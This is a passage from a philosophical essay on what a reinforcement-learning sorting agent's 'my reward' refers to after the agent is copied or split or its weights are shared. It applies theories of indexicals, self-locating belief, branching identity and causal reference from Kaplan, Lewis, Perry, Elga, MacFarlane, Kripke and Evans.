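Suppose both copies believe "my reward for the last parcel was 1", when register B shows 1 and register C shows 0. For Kaplan, the copies think different contents under the same character. For Lewis, they ascribe the same property to themselves, but only one of them has it. Lewis preferred his description because he wanted the object of a belief to characterise the state of the believer's head and what that state causes. The same copy is right on both accounts, so we don't have to choose between them to answer the copy question.

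Lewis extended the account to desire. A man lost in a library wants to find his way out. In some possible worlds, several people are in exactly his predicament and only some escape. He neither likes nor dislikes such a world as a whole, because he wants to be one of those who escape. In the same way, a copy that wants a high reward wants to be the program whose belt gets the fast camera.

John Perry argued that thoughts of this kind are essential for explaining action. In his best-known example, retold in Ninan's *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he only stopped and turned the sack upright when he realised "I am making a mess". Similarly, a copy might read on a depot dashboard that the program at register B is losing reward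 because of a dirty lens, and do nothing until it realises that the lens is its own.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that "I" plays a special role in the supermarket story. In their version, a shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. She acts once she learns that they are the same man. Perhaps the original story is just another case of someone thinking of one thing in two ways without realising it.

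Ninan grants that the supermarket story is open to this objection, so he uses a different example. A bear is chasing one of two hikers. They agree about which hiker it is chasing and that it will maul him unless he curls up, and they both want him to escape. He curls up and his friend calls for help. If agreeing means believing the same content, and if people with the same relevant beliefs and desires act alike when other things are equal, then both hikers should have curled up. Ninan concludes that no single kind of content can account for both agreement and action. Cappelen and Dever could reply that other things aren't equal, since only the first hiker can perform the action that *he* curls up. Ninan answers that there is also the plain action of curling up, which either hiker could perform. The same argument applies to two copies that agree about every lens and register in the depot,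 so something besides the facts they agree on has to explain why only one of them starts its own cleaning cycle.

### Does a network need an explicit "my"?

The sorter's value estimate may be a single number, such as 0.8, and nothing in the network may mark whose reward it predicts. Perry discussed thoughts that leave out what they are about in this way in *Thought Without Representation* (1986). When someone looks out of the window and says "it is raining", the weather in a particular place makes the remark true or false, though no word stands for the place. Perry called the place an unarticulated constituent of the remark. He imagined the inhabitants of Z-land, who never travel and never hear about the weather elsewhere. They don't even need an idea of Z-land, because the weather they see is the weather that determines whether they need umbrellas.

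A sorter that deals with only one reward stream is like a Z-lander. Its estimate concerns its own reward because that reward corrects the estimate, which in turn guides the sorter's own choices. Lewis's theory also doesn't need an explicit "my". Holton (2005) points out in a teaching handout that Lewis puts the self into the attitude of self-ascription, so it doesn't have to appear in the content as well.

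An agent that keeps track of other agents' rewards also needs to mark which reward is its own. Engineers could train one network to play the red, blue and green players in a game, and have it output three value estimates. Each estimate's position would show which player it belonged to, and the network would have to use the estimate for the player it was moving. This marking could still be very simple. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, an online essay about selfishness and AI design, a reader compares an agent's pointer to itself with a file offset, a number that gives a position in a computer's storage. Moving the number to another computer makes it point to different data, but moving the whole computer doesn't.

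Ruth Millikan rejected the indexical account of these thoughts in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* quotes her view that they are "indeed essential, but they are not indexical". A listener has to know who is speaking to be able to interpret "I", but a thought can guide its thinker without anyone interpreting it in this way. Millikan went further in 2001 and denied that thought contains any indexicals, but by 2012 she again allowed that there might be mental counterparts of "here" and "now".

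The simplest thoughts Perry describes depend on context but contain no symbol for the self. On Millikan's account, a thinker does have a mental symbol for itself, but the symbol's reference doesn't depend on a contextual rule. *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* calls the alternative to the indexical rule Millian, after John Stuart Mill's view of names. Under the Millian rule, the concept of oneself refers to a certain individual, who happens to be the thinker. The paper argues that the indexical rule explains no more than the Millian one, because either rule needs a further account of why it holds.

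The two rules always give the same answer for a person who has never been copied, but they can give different answers after copying. An indexical concept changes its referent when it moves to a new thinker, whereas a copied name would normally keep its old one, just as a photocopied letter about Maria is still about Maria. A follower of Millikan could say that the copied concept becomes a new name once it begins to guide a different machine. That would give the same answers as the indexical rule, but the concept's reference would then depend on its role in the machine, and the follower would need Millikan's general theory of reference to explain how.

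### A copy that doesn't know which copy it is

Kaplan gives an example similar to the lost hiker, in which a kidnapped heiress in the trunk of a car can think "it is quiet here now" without knowing where she is or what time it is.

Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, asks how confident a thinker with a duplicate should be about which of the two he is. Dr Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from his moon base, learns that the Philosophy Defense Force has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the base, and that the two have indistinguishable experiences. He also learns that the Force will torture Dup unless Dup does what would amount to surrendering if Dr Evil did it. Elga argues that Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil, and should therefore surrender.

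To support the equal split, Elga describes a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. On waking, he has four possibilities to consider, because the coin may have landed heads (H) or tails (T), and he may be Al (A) or the duplicate (D). Elga makes three claims about his probabilities:

P(H) = 0.1

P(H | HA or TA) = 0.1

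P(H | HA or TD) = 0.1

The second equation holds because the coin has no bearing on who he is. The third is controversial. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about how the coin landed, so he should still give heads a probability of 10%. The last two equations imply that TA and TD are equally likely. Tails has a probability of 0.9, so TA and TD each have a probability of 0.45. By the second equation, TA makes up nine tenths of the probability that he is Al, so the probability that he is Al is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5.

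Elga limits this principle to predicaments within the same possible world. He thinks it would be absurd to conclude that you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person.

None of this makes "I" ambiguous. When Dup thinks "perhaps I am Dup", he is thinking about Dup. Suppose that after the split each copy knows that one belt earns an average reward of 0.9 per parcel and the other 0.7, but doesn't know which belt it has. By Elga's reasoning, each should expect 0.8, but this is still an estimate of the reward from one particular register.

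### Three designs for a selfish agent

An agent that can think about its own reward doesn't have to care only about that reward. Wei Dai's essay compares three ways of building an agent that does care mainly about itself. The first agent values what it perceives. The second has a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of the agent, written when the agent is created. The third begins by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

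When the copy runs beside the original, these designs lead to different choices about the depot's fast camera. If both programs have the first design, each tries to get the camera for its own belt. If both have the second, with a description that includes serial number 0417, both try to get it for the original's belt. If both have the third, each pursues reward for both programs until they see different parcels, and after that only for itself.

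Wei Dai points out that the first and third designs can lead an agent to want to change its own values. In an example from the discussion below the essay, one copy will choose, after the copying, between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist of the first kind would prefer its successor to choose the 2 units. But if that successor is the same kind of egoist, it will take the 1 unit for itself. A separate and harder question is what the agent's earlier thoughts about its future reward referred to.

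People's values can also contain indexicals, which matters to anyone who wants a machine to learn them. Suppose people care about "our" suffering. If a machine adopted the rule, which is to care about the suffering of one's own kind, it would care about the suffering of machines like itself. If it adopted the referent of "our" instead, it would care about human suffering, but it would lack one of people's reasons for caring, which is that humans are their own kind.

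### Which thinker, when the weights are shared?

Kaplan's theory takes the agent of each context as given, which is reasonable for people because it is usually obvious who is speaking. When many instances run on one set of weights, the thinker could be the weights, a running instance, a single conversation or even one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). Suppose three instances each sort a parcel and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 1. For a sorter, a shift at the belt can be treated as the equivalent of a conversation.

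| If the thinker is | "My reward" refers to |
|---|---|
| The weights | The rewards of all instances, which total 2 for this round |
| The instance | The stream from its own belt: 1, 0 or 1 |
| The conversation or shift | Only the rewards that belong to that conversation or shift |
| The forward pass | At most the reward for one decision, which arrives after the pass has ended |

Lewis provides some support for the idea that a thinker can be very short-lived. He describes an insomniac who knows he will lie awake all night on a certain date but still wonders what time it is. Lewis attributes the wondering to a brief slice of the man, because only a slice can be located at 3:49 and not know it. A forward pass resembles such a slice, but it receives no reward while it lasts, so "my reward" would have to mean the reward of some longer process that includes it.

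Kaplan remarks that "here" and "now" are vague about how large a place or time they cover. "Here" may mean this room or this city. Human bodies are separate enough that "I" is seldom vague in this way, but for a program with shared weights it might be. The belief "my reward went up this evening" could then be true of the whole pool and false of one belt, and nothing would determine which is meant.

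Asking whether two processes are "the same AI" doesn't avoid the difficulty, because they may share weights but not a memory store, or an earlier stretch of text but not a reward. One instance that acts as three players can have three reward streams, so even "the instance" may be too large to be the thinker. If two instances receive a joint reward, "my reward" refers to the same thing for both. A model's own statements about what it is, however consistent, don't settle what the thinker is, since a statement like "I am this conversation" is true if the thinker is the conversation and false if it is the weights.

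One remedy is to leave the thinker out of the rule and let "my reward" refer to the reward that scores the action this thought helps to choose. If the instances have separate reward streams, each instance's "my reward" then refers to its own reward. But this rule differs from Kaplan's, and under it "my reward" refers to nothing when no reward scores the action. An agent whose concept covered all the instances would need another rule. Kaplan's theory describes what follows from each rule, but it doesn't explain why a particular network's concept follows one rule rather than another.

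### Crossed wires

ThePhrase "delivered to" also needs an explanation. Suppose that after the split each program sees its latest reward through an input line from its register, and the training code reads the same register to update the program. The technician then swaps the two input lines. The first program sorts its parcel correctly, register B shows 1, and the training code uses that 1 to update it. But its input line now comes from register C, which shows 0 because the other program has made a mistake, so the first program believes "my reward for the last parcel was 0". This belief is true if "delivered to" refers to the input line, but false if it refers to the training update.

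Ordinary uses of "my" suggest a third possibility. If a payroll office sends an employee's salary to a colleague, the employee can complain that her salary went to the wrong person. By "my salary" she means the money she earned, even though someone else received it. On this reading, the sorter's "my reward" would be the number at B, which is also the number in its update.

A different mistake separates what the program earned from what updates it. Suppose the technician leaves the input lines alone but makes the training code use each register to update the wrong program. In a common form of training called policy gradient, the update is the reward multiplied by the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the chosen action more likely. If the two programs handle unrelated parcels, the other program's reward r′ is independent of this program's action a, and the average update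 is

E[r′ ∇ log π(a)] = E[r′] × E[∇ log π(a)] = 0

Here π(a) is the probability that the program gives to its action, and the last factor always averages to zero. So on average the program learns nothing from the swapped rewards. Sorting better can't raise the number in its own update, but it still raises the program's reward if "my reward" means the number it earned.

Before either mistake occurred, all three relations picked out the same register, so the program never had to distinguish them. The indexical rule determines whose reward is meant, but another theory is needed to explain what makes a reward that program's own.

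### Notes from another copy

According to Kaplan's rules, "I am not here now" is false whenever anyone says it, but on an answering machine it is often true. Kaplan suggested that "now" in such a message refers to the time of playback. Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, develops the idea by letting the rules vary with the kind of context. In conversation, "I" refers to the speaker. On an answering machine, it refers roughly to the owner of the line, and "here" and "now" refer to the place and time of playback. On a postcard, "I" refers to the writer, and "here" and "now" refer to the place and time of writing. Michaelson thinks that such conventions arise because people need to coordinate. When a device is new, several rules would work equally well, and once people expect one of them, everybody has a reason to follow it.

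Stefano Predelli instead evaluates the message at the context the speaker intends. Michaelson thinks this allows too many interpretations. The philosopher Wayne Davis argues that departures from Kaplan's rules are more common than either side has recognised and occur even in ordinary English reports of what people say and think.

Copies of a program can also leave notes for one another. Suppose the original writes "my lens is dirty, clean it before the evening" in a shared file, and the copy reads it. If the programs use the file to send each other messages, the note is about the original's lens. But if each program treats the file as its own memory, the note is in effect about the reader's lens, and the copy may clean its own lens instead of the original's. How the programs have learned to use the file could determine which convention applies.

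The records that a copy inherits raise the same problem. The original stored "my reward for parcel 5,000 was 1" when the reward came through register A. The record is true as a message from the original, but as a record of the copy's own past it is false or refers to nothing, because the copy hadn't started when that parcel arrived. Kaplan quotes Frege's remark that someone who wants to repeat today what he said yesterday with the word "today" has to say "yesterday". Similarly, a technician who wants the copy's records to keep their content should replace "my reward" with "the original's reward".

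## Thoughts about future reward before a split

When the original stored "my reward for parcel 5,000 was 1", the reward had already arrived, so later copying couldn't change which reward the record was about. But a value estimate is about future reward. Copying the program after it forms the estimate but before the reward arrives can affect what the estimate was about from the start.

In the split without an original, the program thinks "my future reward will be more than 5" just before the technician halts it. After the split, the copy at register B will receive a total reward of 10 over its working life, and the copy at register C, which has a poor camera, will receive a total of 2. If the discount factor is 1 and no reward arrives between the thought and the split, "my future reward" could refer to 10, 2, their sum of 12, their average of 6, or nothing.

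The indexical rule works well after the split, because each copy is the thinker of its own thoughts. But before the split, a single process does the thinking, and two later programs have equal claims to be its continuation. The same structure appears in philosophers' thought experiments about surgeons who divide a person in two, and in the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a physicist who measures an electron splits into two who see different results.

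### Two programs that share a past

In *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Lu (2022) describes a problem that Derek Parfit found in such cases. The original can't be identical to both copies, because the copies would then be identical to each other, and they aren't. It could be identical to just one, but the split is symmetrical, so only a trivial difference could decide which. If it is identical to neither, one might conclude that the original ended when the technician halted it and never had any future reward.

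David Lewis tried to avoid this result in "Survival and Identity" (1976). He took a person to be a whole life made up of brief stages. Two people can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch. On this view there were two sorters all along, one whose life leads to register B and one whose life leads to register C. "My" therefore has two candidate referents before the split, and so does "my future reward", namely 10 and 2.

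Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, considered what two such people can think while they still share a stage. Any thought the shared stage has belongs to both people, so they can't have different thoughts at that time. If they don't expect the split, the "me" in their thought is like a description that fits two things. Lewis concluded that the desire "let me survive" can't be satisfied in this case because it falsely presupposes a single person. By the same reasoning, the sorter's prediction falsely presupposes a single program, and "my future reward" refers to nothing.

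People who do expect the split can have plural desires instead. Lewis distinguished "let at least one of us survive" from "let all of us survive". The sorter can likewise predict "at least one of us will receive more than 5", which is true, or "each of us will receive more than 5", which is false. Parfit objected that a person who dies soon after the split doesn't get what he wanted just because somebody else lives on. Lewis granted that a desire for that person's survival in particular would go unsatisfied, but he denied that a shared stage could have such a desire.

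Lewis also thought that people who don't expect to split must have the "at least one of us" desire without noticing it. A similar claim about the sorter's predictions is harder to believe, because a value estimate is a single number, and nothing in a program that has never modelled copying seems to make that number a prediction about at least one of several programs.

### One program before, two after

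John Perry's "Can the Self Divide?" (1972) assigns a single subject to thoughts before a split. The course notes *Other versions of multiple occupancy* (1999) explain this with an example in which a person called A divides, and one of the resulting people wakes in a sunny room and the other in a dark room. Before the operation, "A" refers to a whole Y-shaped lifetime, with one stem and two arms, so it is correct to say in advance both "A will be in the sunny room" and "A will be in the dark room". After the operation, "A" no longer refers to a definite lifetime. The number of people who were in A's room before the operation also depends on when we ask. The correct answer is one if we ask before the operation and two if we ask afterwards.

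For the sorter, this makes both "I will receive 10" and "I will receive 2" true before the split. The phrase "*my* future reward" is still problematic because it presupposes a single amount, and the Y-shaped lifetime has a different amount on each arm.

Lewis's stages are metaphysically controversial, and in *Time, Fission, and Personal Identity* Perry denies some critics' claim that he needs them too. Theodore Sider's *All the World's a Stage* instead identifies the person with the momentary stage. "I will see the result" is then true if the present stage has a suitable later counterpart that sees it. A stage can have two such counterparts, so a physicist about to split will see one result and will also see the other. Baber (2024) extends the idea to personal names. On Baber's account, there is one person before the split and two afterwards, each of whom "was" that person, and the question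 of how many there were "all along" has no answer. If Baber is right, the sorter's "my" has a definite referent before the split, and only "future reward" has two candidate referents.

### One process, two thoughts

In *Branching and Uncertainty*, Saunders and Wallace (2008) agree with Lewis that people overlap before a split, but not that they share a single thought. They wanted to explain how a physicist who believes the Everett interpretation and knows that both results will occur can still be uncertain what she will see. They ascribe thoughts to whole persons at a time, so one event in one brain counts as two thoughts. Belnap and Müller complained in *Branching with Uncertain Semantics* that Saunders and Wallace never state their rules of meaning explicitly. The rules Belnap and Müller propose instead leave out sentences containing "I", which are the ones that matter for a reward concept.

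Saunders (2016), in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, states rules under which a person belongs to one branch, and "F will be the case" is true on a branch if F is true in that branch's own future. In the depot case, these rules give the original two thoughts. One belongs to the program bound for B, refers to 10, and is true. The other belongs to the program bound for C, refers to 2, and is false. Neither program can tell which it is, so on this account the problem is ignorance rather than indeterminacy.

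Tappenden (2007), in *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis*, objects that deciding who made a remark is different from deciding what its words refer to. Normally the two questions are answered together, because the words "this is my body" occur at a stage that belongs to only one body, and that fixes which body the speaker means. Before a split, the stage belongs to two bodies, and nothing about the remark connects one use of "my" to one body and another use to the other. Saying that there are two remarks therefore doesn't explain how each gets its own referent. The original sorter has the same difficulty, since its thought occurs once, in one memory that isn't yet wired to B or C.

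Lu takes no position on whether to say "there were two programs before the split" and asks what the two programs could be ignorant of. If the phrase only means that the same early stages can be combined with either set of later stages, then neither program has a further fact to learn.

Saunders defends his rules with an argument he credits to David Wallace. If the Everett interpretation is true, people have been branching for as long as they have talked about the future, and the best interpretation of their words makes most of what they ordinarily say true. Saunders contrasts this with teleporters and brain transplants, where ordinary usage gives less guidance. A sorter that formed its reward concept over months before anyone copied it is more like a brain transplant patient. The argument would have more force for an agent that engineers copied many times a day while it was learning.

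The depot could also have run the original on two machines in lockstep, then connected one machine to B and the other to C. There would then have been two tokens of the thought before the split, and each could have referred to the future reward of its own machine. An engineer could check whether there were two by counting the machines. The corresponding question in physics, whether branches share a past or merely have exactly similar pasts, is disputed, and Saunders thinks the mathematics doesn't settle it.

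### Supervaluation

If the original had one thought with two candidate referents, one way to decide which of its predictions were true is to apply the rule already used for beliefs about two registers. A prediction is true if it is true for every candidate, false if it is false for every candidate, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this supervaluation, and in 1970 R. H. Thomason applied it to statements about an open future. The table gives the results for the sorter, first with the candidates 10 and 2 and then with a third candidate added.

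| "My future reward will be..." | Candidates 10 and 2 | With the sum, 12, added | With the average, 6, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1 | True | True | True |
| more than 5 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| more than 11 | False | Neither | False |
| either 10 or 2 | True | Neither | Neither |

When the candidates are 10 and 2, "either 10 or 2" is true even though "10" and "2" are each neither true nor false. Some philosophers think this distorts the meaning of "or". MacFarlane (2007) replies in *Truth in the Garden of Forking Paths* that "or" works as usual on each candidate taken separately, and that truth-value gaps appear only when we combine the results.

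The last two columns show that the choice of candidates matters. On Lewis's view, 10 and 2 are candidates because each is the future reward of a program that shares the original's stages. Neither copy ever receives 12 or 6, so including either number requires a separate argument.

An argument for the sum would have to show that "my" covers both copies taken together, as "our" does in "our household income". Perry's Y-shaped lifetime includes both arms, but adding across them requires an extra rule. If a man who weighs 80 kg is about to divide into two men of 80 kg, it doesn't follow that "my weight next year" refers to 160 kg. Designers could supply a rule for adding rewards, for example by crediting the original with everything its copies earn, but the original's concept would still have to follow that rule.

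The average might seem to follow from how learners are trained. Suppose engineers repeat this split many times and use both copies' rewards to correct one shared estimate, v, by making the squared error as small as possible:

(v − 10)² + (v − 2)²

This is smallest when v = 6. But the number an estimate settles on needn't be what the estimate is about. A program trained to predict the roll of a fair die settles on 3.5, but its prediction is about the next roll, which can't be 3.5. An agent might choose to maximize the sum or the average, but that wouldn't show what its earlier thought referred to, because how an agent ought to weigh its copies is a separate question.

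### Judging the thought afterwards

In *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, MacFarlane (2003) argues that supervaluation is right only from certain standpoints. Suppose Jake says "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" while the matter is still open. His claim seems neither true nor false. The next day, during a sea battle, Sally tells him that his claim was true, and she seems right too. MacFarlane accepts both verdicts by making a claim's truth depend on the point from which it is assessed, as well as the point at which it was made. Someone who assesses the claim later should consider only the futures that lead to her own position.

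If we replace possible futures with the sorter's two continuations, the thought "my future reward will be more than 5" is neither true nor false before the split. It is true as assessed by the copy at B and false as assessed by the copy at C. Because the engineer is not a continuation of the original, MacFarlane's rule for assessors who can't be reached from the original thought requires her to consider both copies, so for her it is still neither true nor false. The engineer and both copies can agree that "my future reward will be more than 1" was true.

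The original continues at both belts, so there is no hidden fact about which copy it really became. People may be tempted to look for one, and MacFarlane compares a similar temptation about branching worlds to picturing a car on a stretch of road that belongs to both Route 66 and Interstate 40. The car will have to take one road when they split, but if the world branches, the people in it branch too.

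Gareth Evans had already objected to views of this kind that a speaker needs to know what to aim at, and can't aim at being correct at some times and incorrect at others. MacFarlane answers that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it when challenged or else withdrawing it, and that what counts as a good defence can change with time. He concedes that this may not carry over to judgements, which may aim at truth more directly than assertions do. A value estimate is more like a judgement, so his answer may not apply to it. The closest equivalent to a challenge is the error that training computes. If the original's estimate was 6, the error is +4 for the copy at B and −4 for the copy at C, so the same estimate was too low judged by one copy's reward and too high judged by the other's. This fits MacFarlane's view, but someone who holds that the estimate had two candidates all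 along would expect the same errors.

MacFarlane also narrowed his case. In the 2007 paper he accepts that a defender of supervaluation can let people say today that what they said yesterday was true, because they are calling the proposition true, not the act of uttering it. He rests his argument on the word "actually" instead. The supervaluationist's reply is less useful for the sorter. "It will be sunny on Tuesday" expresses the same proposition on every branch, and the branches differ in their weather. The sorter's two copies are in the same depot with the same facts, and it is unclear whose reward the proposition is about. Besson and Hattiangadi (2019), in *Assessment Sensitivity about Future Contingents, Vindication and Self-Refutation*, argue that MacFarlane's view refutes itself even if one grants all his assumptions.

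### Can a later split change an earlier thought?

Suppose the sorter makes its prediction on Monday, and the owner doesn't decide until Friday whether to split it. The prediction was about one program's reward if she leaves the sorter alone, but if she splits it, there are two programs whose reward the prediction could have been about, or none. It seems wrong that a decision on Friday could change what the program was thinking on Monday.

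One reply is that the meaning stays the same and only the referent depends on what happens on Friday. "The winner of Saturday's race" has a clear meaning on Monday, although which horse it refers to depends on the race. This reply is convincing for "future reward", whose referent depends on later events anyway, but less convincing for "my", because we can normally know on Monday who said "I" that day.

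Lewis accepts that the "me" in a shared stage's desire fails to refer, even though the desire is no different from the one that would be there if no split were coming. Descriptivism similarly implied that installing a copy at the far end of the depot affected the original's thoughts. For Saunders and Wallace, even the number of thoughts the program had on Monday depends on what the owner does on Friday.

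Perry and Sider can give a better answer for "my" by saying that Monday's thought is about the one program that exists on Monday, and that Friday's decision affects only what happens later. MacFarlane can also keep the content of Monday's thought the same, since on his view the split changes which assessors there will be. But none of these replies gives "my future reward" a single amount if the split happens.

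How much this matters depends on how much of the predicted reward comes after the split. If the original is due to receive 3 before the technician halts it, that reward counts towards both candidates, which become 13 and 5, so "more than 4" is true of both. Discounting also brings the candidates closer together. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with each copy's reward arriving all at once 20 steps after the next reward, the 10 and the 2 are worth about 1.22 and 0.24 at the time of the estimate, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 to just under 1.

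## Causal history: the register the concept came from

When the original predicted its future reward, later events could affect what the prediction was about. Causal theories of reference rely mostly on earlier events. They hold that the origin of a name or concept can make it refer to a thing, even if the thinker's descriptions fit something else. Every copy of the parcel sorter got its concept of reward from the months the original spent connected to register A.

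### Naming and passing on

Kripke gave the theory its best-known form in his lectures *Naming and Necessity*. Cappelen and Dever divide his account into three parts. First, someone attaches a name to a thing, as parents do when they name a baby. The name then spreads from speaker to speaker, and each person who learns it intends to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Finally, someone far along this chain uses the name, and it refers to the thing that was originally named. A man who has only heard Richard Feynman mentioned in a market can talk about Feynman, even if he can't tell Feynman from any other physicist. The intention matters because a speaker without it can use the same name for something else. If you like the sound of "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you are then using it to refer to the aardvark and not the emperor.

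*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) retells a similar point that Hilary Putnam made about kinds of stuff. On a planet called Twin Earth, the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets say "water" and have the same beliefs about it. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids in the two words' histories. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended this conclusion from words to thoughts (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*). Applying it to a reward concept requires that extension, since the sorter may have no words.

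Putnam's twins are alike inside but think about different things because their histories differ. Two newly started sorters are also alike inside, but they share one history, so the same reasoning suggests they think about the same thing.

The sorter never named anything, but Cappelen and Dever propose that training can take the place of naming. In their example, programmers label past borrowers as high or low risk and score a credit-rating network by how closely it matches the labels. This ties the network's output to the property of being high risk. In the same way, readings from register A were used to correct the sorter's predictions until it predicted those readings well, and this could tie its concept to A.

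It is less clear whether copying a program preserves reference. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network that learns to recognise ducks on a computer in Oslo and is then emailed to Austin, and they ask whether the program in Austin is still about ducks. They find it plausible that many such questions have no answer yet, and that the answers will depend on how people decide to treat these systems. It is natural to say yes in the case of ducks, and nothing strange follows, because "duck" is a general term that applies in both Texas and Norway. But the sorter's concept was tied to one particular register, which stayed behind when the program was copied.

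### Two copies and a wiped register

If copying preserves reference, then when the copy runs beside the original, both programs' concepts refer to A, as they did when the copy inherited a description containing A's serial number.

After the split without an original, both copies think about the register that the technician wiped. A causal theory allows this, just as it allows "Napoleon" to refer to a man who is dead. "My reward" therefore has a referent, which it lacked under a description that nothing fits. But the wiped register will never record another reward, so neither copy can satisfy its desire, however well it sorts.

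When instances share weights, the register their concept came from depends on when the sharing began. If the owner trained one sorter at register A and later ran its weights at many belts, every instance's concept goes back to A. If many instances contributed rewards from the first day, the concept comes from all of their registers together.

The theory works well for the original, whose thoughts stay the same when someone installs a copy at the far end of the depot. It gets harder to believe for the copy as time passes. After a year at its own belt, the copy has corrected its predictions against register B millions of times, and it would be strange if every one of those predictions were a mistaken thought about A.

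### How a name can move

Gareth Evans raised the same difficulty for Kripke's theory in 1973. In one of his cases, two mothers name their newborn babies, and a nurse then swaps them by accident. Nobody ever finds out. The man everyone later calls Jack is not the baby who was given that name, but it would be absurd to say that his friends have been talking about somebody else all his life.

Evans also used the real example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and passed the name on as that of an island. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, uses a simplified version in which Polo and everyone after him intended to use the name as earlier speakers had. The chain back to the mainland is therefore unbroken, but the name now refers to the island.

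Evans concluded that Kripke had picked the wrong causal link. According to *Evans*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes on the paper, he thought the important link runs from the thing to the information speakers associate with its name. The name refers to the dominant source of that information, even if much of it is false. Today's beliefs about Madagascar come mostly from the island, so "Madagascar" names the island.

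How much information people pass on can then affect what a name refers to. In another of Evans's cases, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the town's elders mistake him for Turnip. Younger people learn the name from the elders, who then die. If the elders said little about the youth, the hermit becomes the dominant source of the younger people's information, and the name comes to refer to him. If the elders told many stories about the youth, the name may still refer to the youth, and the townspeople would admit on learning the facts that the hermit isn't Turnip. A copied sorter is like a young person who inherits everything the elders knew. Register A is at first the source of all the copy's information about reward, and the more the copy inherits, the longer A is likely to stay dominant.

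Michael Devitt stayed closer to Kripke. He held that many events, not only the first naming, can tie a name to a thing. Michaelson illustrates this with the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias, who in the simplified story sights the island and says he has found Madagascar. Two thoughts cause this remark, one involving the old name, which still refers to the mainland, and one that comes from seeing the island. If enough remarks like this follow, the name shifts to the island after a period in which its reference is indeterminate. For the copied sorter, each reading from register B would be like Dias's remark, because the inherited concept comes from A and the number on the input line comes from B.

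### Counting rewards

Suppose A supplied 1,000,000 rewards before the copying and B supplies 50,000 a day afterwards. If every reward counts equally as a source of the concept, B's share after t days is

50,000t / (1,000,000 + 50,000t) = t / (20 + t)

| Days since copying | B's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 60 | 75% |
| 365 | 95% |

B becomes the larger source just after day 20. If "dominant" means "more than half", the copy's concept refers to A until then and to B afterward. After a split, each copy's concept would shift from the wiped register to its own in the same way. A copy that never receives another reward stays at t = 0, so its concept refers to A permanently.

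Day 20 is hard to defend as the exact moment of change. Nothing special happens inside the program that day, and the date depends on counting every reward equally. If each reward from B counts w times as much as one from A, B overtakes A after 20/w days, which is 2 days if w is 10 and 200 days if w is one tenth. Michaelson describes theories like Devitt's and Evans's as voting schemes, because someone has to decide how heavily to discount old votes and how much extra weight to give to direct contact. If the bonus for recent contact is large, names change their reference too easily, but if it is small, Dias's crew would go on saying false things about the mainland long after they had landed on the island.

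Evans's theory also doesn't specify what to count when identifying the dominant source. The theory is about the source of information, and a million rewards needn't leave a million pieces of information behind. By the earlier calculation, B becomes the main source of the present value estimate at the 69th parcel, which takes two minutes at 50,000 parcels a day. If we instead count all the rewards ever received, B doesn't become the main source until day 20.

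When there are two sources, there is a case for setting the threshold at one half, because any other figure would favour one of them. But programs can have more than two. Suppose that on day 20 a technician copies the copy and connects the new program to register D. Its history then contains 1,000,000 rewards from A and 1,000,000 from B, and it gains 50,000 a day from D. D becomes the largest single source after 20 more days but takes 40 to supply more than half of the rewards, so between those dates, whether D is dominant depends on which measure is used.

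The choice is starker when instances share weights. If ten instances start with shared weights trained at A, and each receives 50,000 rewards a day, their combined total passes A's after two days. Yet A remains the largest single source until day 20, when each of the ten streams reaches a million rewards and matches A. None of the ten supplies more than a tenth of the total, so after that the weights can have a dominant source only if the whole pool counts as one source. An individual instance might still think about its own stream if it keeps a separate record of its rewards while it runs.

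A defender of Evans or Devitt can accept that the boundary is vague. Nobody can name the day on which "Madagascar" became the island's name, but it is the island's name now. Similarly, the sorter's concept could refer to A on the first morning and to B a year later, even if there is no fact about exactly when the reference changed. This seems the best reply. It provides no principled threshold, but it still gives definite answers for copies that have only just started and for those that have worked at their own belts for a long time.

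### Michaelson's alternative

Michaelson avoids counting votes by rejecting most causal theorists' assumption that only past and present facts can determine what a use of a name refers to. Some features of an event depend on what happens later. For example, whether Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on a recording were the first scat singing depends on whether a new style followed. Likewise, Dias's remark counts as an unintended naming of the island if people went on to use "Madagascar" to coordinate their thoughts and actions around it. If nobody had taken up that use, his remark would have been only a mistake about the mainland.

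In Michaelson's preferred version, Dias takes part in two practices at once. His remark refers to the mainland under the old practice and to the island under the new one. It may be hard to say what the remark refers to without specifying a practice until the old one dies out or Dias's attachment to it weakens.

The theory is about names in a community, so applying it to the sorter means treating the program's repeated use of its concept as a practice. The copy's first reading from B would then begin a new practice if the copy goes on using the concept to guide its work at that belt. If the technician shuts the copy down after one parcel, there is no new practice, and its only belief about a reward was a mistake about A. Two copies could therefore have the same first thought under the same conditions, but the thoughts could differ in reference because a technician shut one copy down after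 its first parcel.

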